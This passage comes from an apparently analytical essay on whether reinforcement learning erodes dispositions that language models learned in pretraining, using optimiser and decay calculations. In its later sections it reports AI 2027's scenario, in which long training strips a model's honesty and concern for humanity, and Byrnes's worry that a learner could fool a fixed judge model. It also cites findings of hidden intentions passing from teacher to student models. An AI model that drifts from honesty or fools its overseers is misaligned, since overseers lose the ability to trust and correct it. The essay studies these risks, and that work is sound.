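A smaller ε in AdamW could make that danger greater. AdamW divides each update by the size of recent gradients, and it adds ε, a tiny number, to the divisor to avoid dividing by zero. The usual value is 10⁻⁸, but Khatri and colleagues used 10⁻¹⁵ so that very small gradients would still count. If a weight's gradients are around 10⁻¹⁰, it moves at about 1% of full speed with the usual ε and at full speed with the smaller one. So with the smaller ε, a weight that a task barely uses could move as fast as one that the task depends on.

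Other optimisers need separate calculations. *INTELLECT-3* (2025) used Muon, also at a learning rate of 0.000001. Muon fixes the update size for a whole matrix of weights instead of for each weight. In plain Muon, a typical weight in a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix moves by only 1/64 of η per update, though some versions scale this back up. The half-life under decay is unchanged if the software applies decay in the same way.

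### Why interference and crowding have no half-life

Decay acts at every step, whatever the model is learning, but interference depends on how much the model still has to learn. In the two-weight network, learning the new input halved the old response. With a learning rate a hundred times smaller, this would take about a hundred times as many steps, but the old response would still end up halved. Once the network had learned the new input, more training on it would do no further damage. Interference could therefore do all its damage in the first few hundred steps of a long run, and it might do almost none in a run of a million steps if the model had little left to learn.

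Just 250 supervised steps took about 25 points off a model's compassion score. Each weight could move at most about 0.0125 in that run, slightly more than in our 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning. Our reinforcement learning run therefore allows enough movement to change a disposition a great deal, though whether it does depends on the direction of the updates.

Earlier stages of post-training can move the weights much more. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, the learning rate summed over every step is about 0.89 for mid-training and 0.20 for supervised fine-tuning, compared with 0.0026 for both stages of reinforcement learning. If an old disposition weakens in a model trained this way, supervised fine-tuning is a more likely cause than slow fading during reinforcement learning.

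The amount of new learning often falls as a run goes on. Khatri and colleagues found that the success rate follows an S-shaped curve. If C is the computing power used so far, the model has made a fraction

1 / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

of its eventual gain, where C_mid is the point at which it has made half the gain and B sets how steep the curve is. Suppose B is 1 and the model reaches the halfway point a tenth of the way through a run. It has made 91% of the possible gain by the end, and a run twice as long would add only about 4 percentage points. If interference followed the gain in reward, doubling the run would add little damage.

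However, developers try to prevent this levelling off. *INTELLECT-3* stopped sampling problems that the model always solved, because the model no longer learned anything from them. R1-Zero improved sharply after 8,200 steps, when its developers doubled the maximum length of its attempts. New problems or longer attempts can start another period of fast learning and interference. The model's features can also keep changing when its score barely changes.

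R1-Zero's developers replaced the reference model for the KL penalty with the latest version every 400 steps. After the first replacement, the penalty measured change from a model that had already learned from the earlier steps. The run was long enough for about 26 replacements, so even a strong penalty would not have kept the final model close to its pretrained version.

Crowding also depends on what the model learns, because new features damage an old one most when they resemble it. A few thousand steps on one unfamiliar kind of task might crowd the danger feature more than a million steps that only refine existing features.

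### If reinforcement learning outgrows pretraining

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, expects training for agency to have a significant effect as it comes to use more computing power than pretraining. In *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), a detailed scenario about a fictional company, developers first train a model to be helpful, harmless and honest, and then long training on difficult tasks gradually distorts that character. By the time of a model called Agent-4, concern for what humanity wants has almost disappeared.

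Most of the changes in the scenario come from rewards that favour them. For example, the model's idea of honesty changes so that it no longer gets in the way of success. One change is closer to fading. The model at first gathers resources to help people, and it reasons through this purpose each time. This reasoning uses computing power and sometimes gets in the way, so training gradually removes it, and the model goes on gathering resources without the original reason. Kokotajlo and his co-authors call this account of the model's psychology their best-guess speculation.

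Decay and drift don't grow in proportion to computing power. According to Khatri and colleagues, the reinforcement learning for R1-Zero used 3.75% as much computing power as its pretraining. If DeepSeek had matched pretraining's computing power by running more steps of the same kind, it would have needed about 277,000 steps. With λ at 0.1, decay would have removed about 8% of an idle weight, and random drift would have changed it by a similar amount. An 8% loss in the danger feature's contribution would lower the warning rate from 30% to about 26%.

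A reinforcement learning run would have to be far longer to change idle weights as much as pretraining can. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) pretrained a model with a billion weights for 95,368 steps at a learning rate of 0.0004, then trained it with reinforcement learning for at most 3,000 steps. At a learning rate of 0.000001, reinforcement learning would need about 38 million steps to allow as much total movement as that pretraining did.

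Reinforcement learning steps are also slow, because the model has to write out its attempts before it can learn from them. *INTELLECT-3* reports about 1,500 seconds per step on 480 processors. At that pace, a year of uninterrupted training is about 21,000 steps, so the 6.9 million steps it takes for decay to halve an idle weight would last about 330 years. Faster hardware, shorter tasks, or a higher learning rate would shorten that time.

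Given these figures, an ordinary increase in reinforcement learning is unlikely to erase a disposition through decay or drift. Interference is harder to rule out, because 277,000 steps on new and difficult tasks could teach a model a great deal.

Steven Byrnes worries about a more radical change, in which future systems get nearly all of their tendencies from reinforcement learning. He argues that to invent whole new fields of science, a system would have to keep updating its weights as it learns, until it had produced nearly all of its training data itself. He doubts that language models can do this at all, but if they did, he expects it would dilute pretraining's influence.

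A falling share of human text doesn't weaken a disposition by itself, because weights keep their values until an update changes them. But inventing new fields would take a huge amount of learning, which would give interference and crowding many chances to weaken the disposition. Decay could also matter over the thousands of years that Byrnes imagines. If a model updated its weights every 1,500 seconds for 1,000 years, it would make about 21 million updates, and with our settings decay would leave only 12% of an idle weight. So a disposition could survive today's runs and still disappear in the kind of system Byrnes describes.

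One reply to Byrnes is that developers could keep training the model's character while it learns, so that the disposition keeps being exercised. Byrnes answers that such training gets a model to act on a written description of good character, which depends on what those words mean in human text. He sees less reason to expect this to work as the weights move away from their pretrained state. Developers could use a separate, fixed model as a judge, but he expects a powerful learner to find ways to fool it, and weak corrections to fail once the learner has drifted too far.

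### Starting again from human text

The calculations so far treat training as one continuous run. Developers have usually pretrained each major new model from scratch on human text, which restores dispositions that the previous model had lost. If a disposition takes millions of steps to fade and developers start again after 10,000, it will never disappear.

*AI 2027* describes a future without this renewal. An AI company updates one model's weights every day, so the model never finishes learning. Later the company stops launching giant new training runs and relies on almost continuous reinforcement learning, and Agent-4 begins as a copy of Agent-3. If development goes this way, small losses could accumulate across models that the company presents as separate.

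Even a model trained from scratch can inherit behaviour from an older one. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* describes how companies keep an older model's successful answers and reasoning, and mix them into the data for the next model's pretraining or for the training that prepares it for reinforcement learning. Companies include most of this material because it solves problems, but it can also carry attitudes. In experiments that Forethought cites, a student model picked up a teacher model's intentions even though the researchers had removed every case of the teacher acting on them. A student also picked up positive feelings towards a chosen subject, even after models that had been told what to look for had filtered the data.

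Newer models can also learn from what people write online about older ones, though post-training seems to remove most of the effect of writing about AI in general.

Training each new model on human text could limit the loss, provided that human text still makes up a reasonable share of the text about occasions that call for a warning. Suppose human text alone would give a new model a warning rate of 30%, and each model's later training reduces its rate by a tenth. If every model continued from the last one, the rate would be about 10% after ten generations. If every model started from human text alone, the rate would be 27% after later training each time. Now suppose a new model starts at the average rate in its training text. If a fifth of the relevant text came from the previous model and the rest from humans, the rate would settle at about 26%. If four-fifths came from the previous model,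 it would settle at about 19%.

The limit could be lower if developers select the older model's answers in a way that leaves out kindness. For example, if they kept only the shortest correct schedules, few would include a warning to the courier. The next model would then learn by imitation to leave warnings out, which is much faster than losing them through disuse.

Inheritance can also preserve a good disposition. If the older model still warned people in most of its answers, training on those answers would teach the next model to do the same. Forethought expects developers can correct specific, easily noticed behaviours with new training data, but thinks more abstract attitudes could be hard to change quickly. It also finds that models acting as agents don't yet behave consistently towards people other than their users. The courier isn't the model's user, so the older model's answers might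 not teach the next one to treat him consistently.
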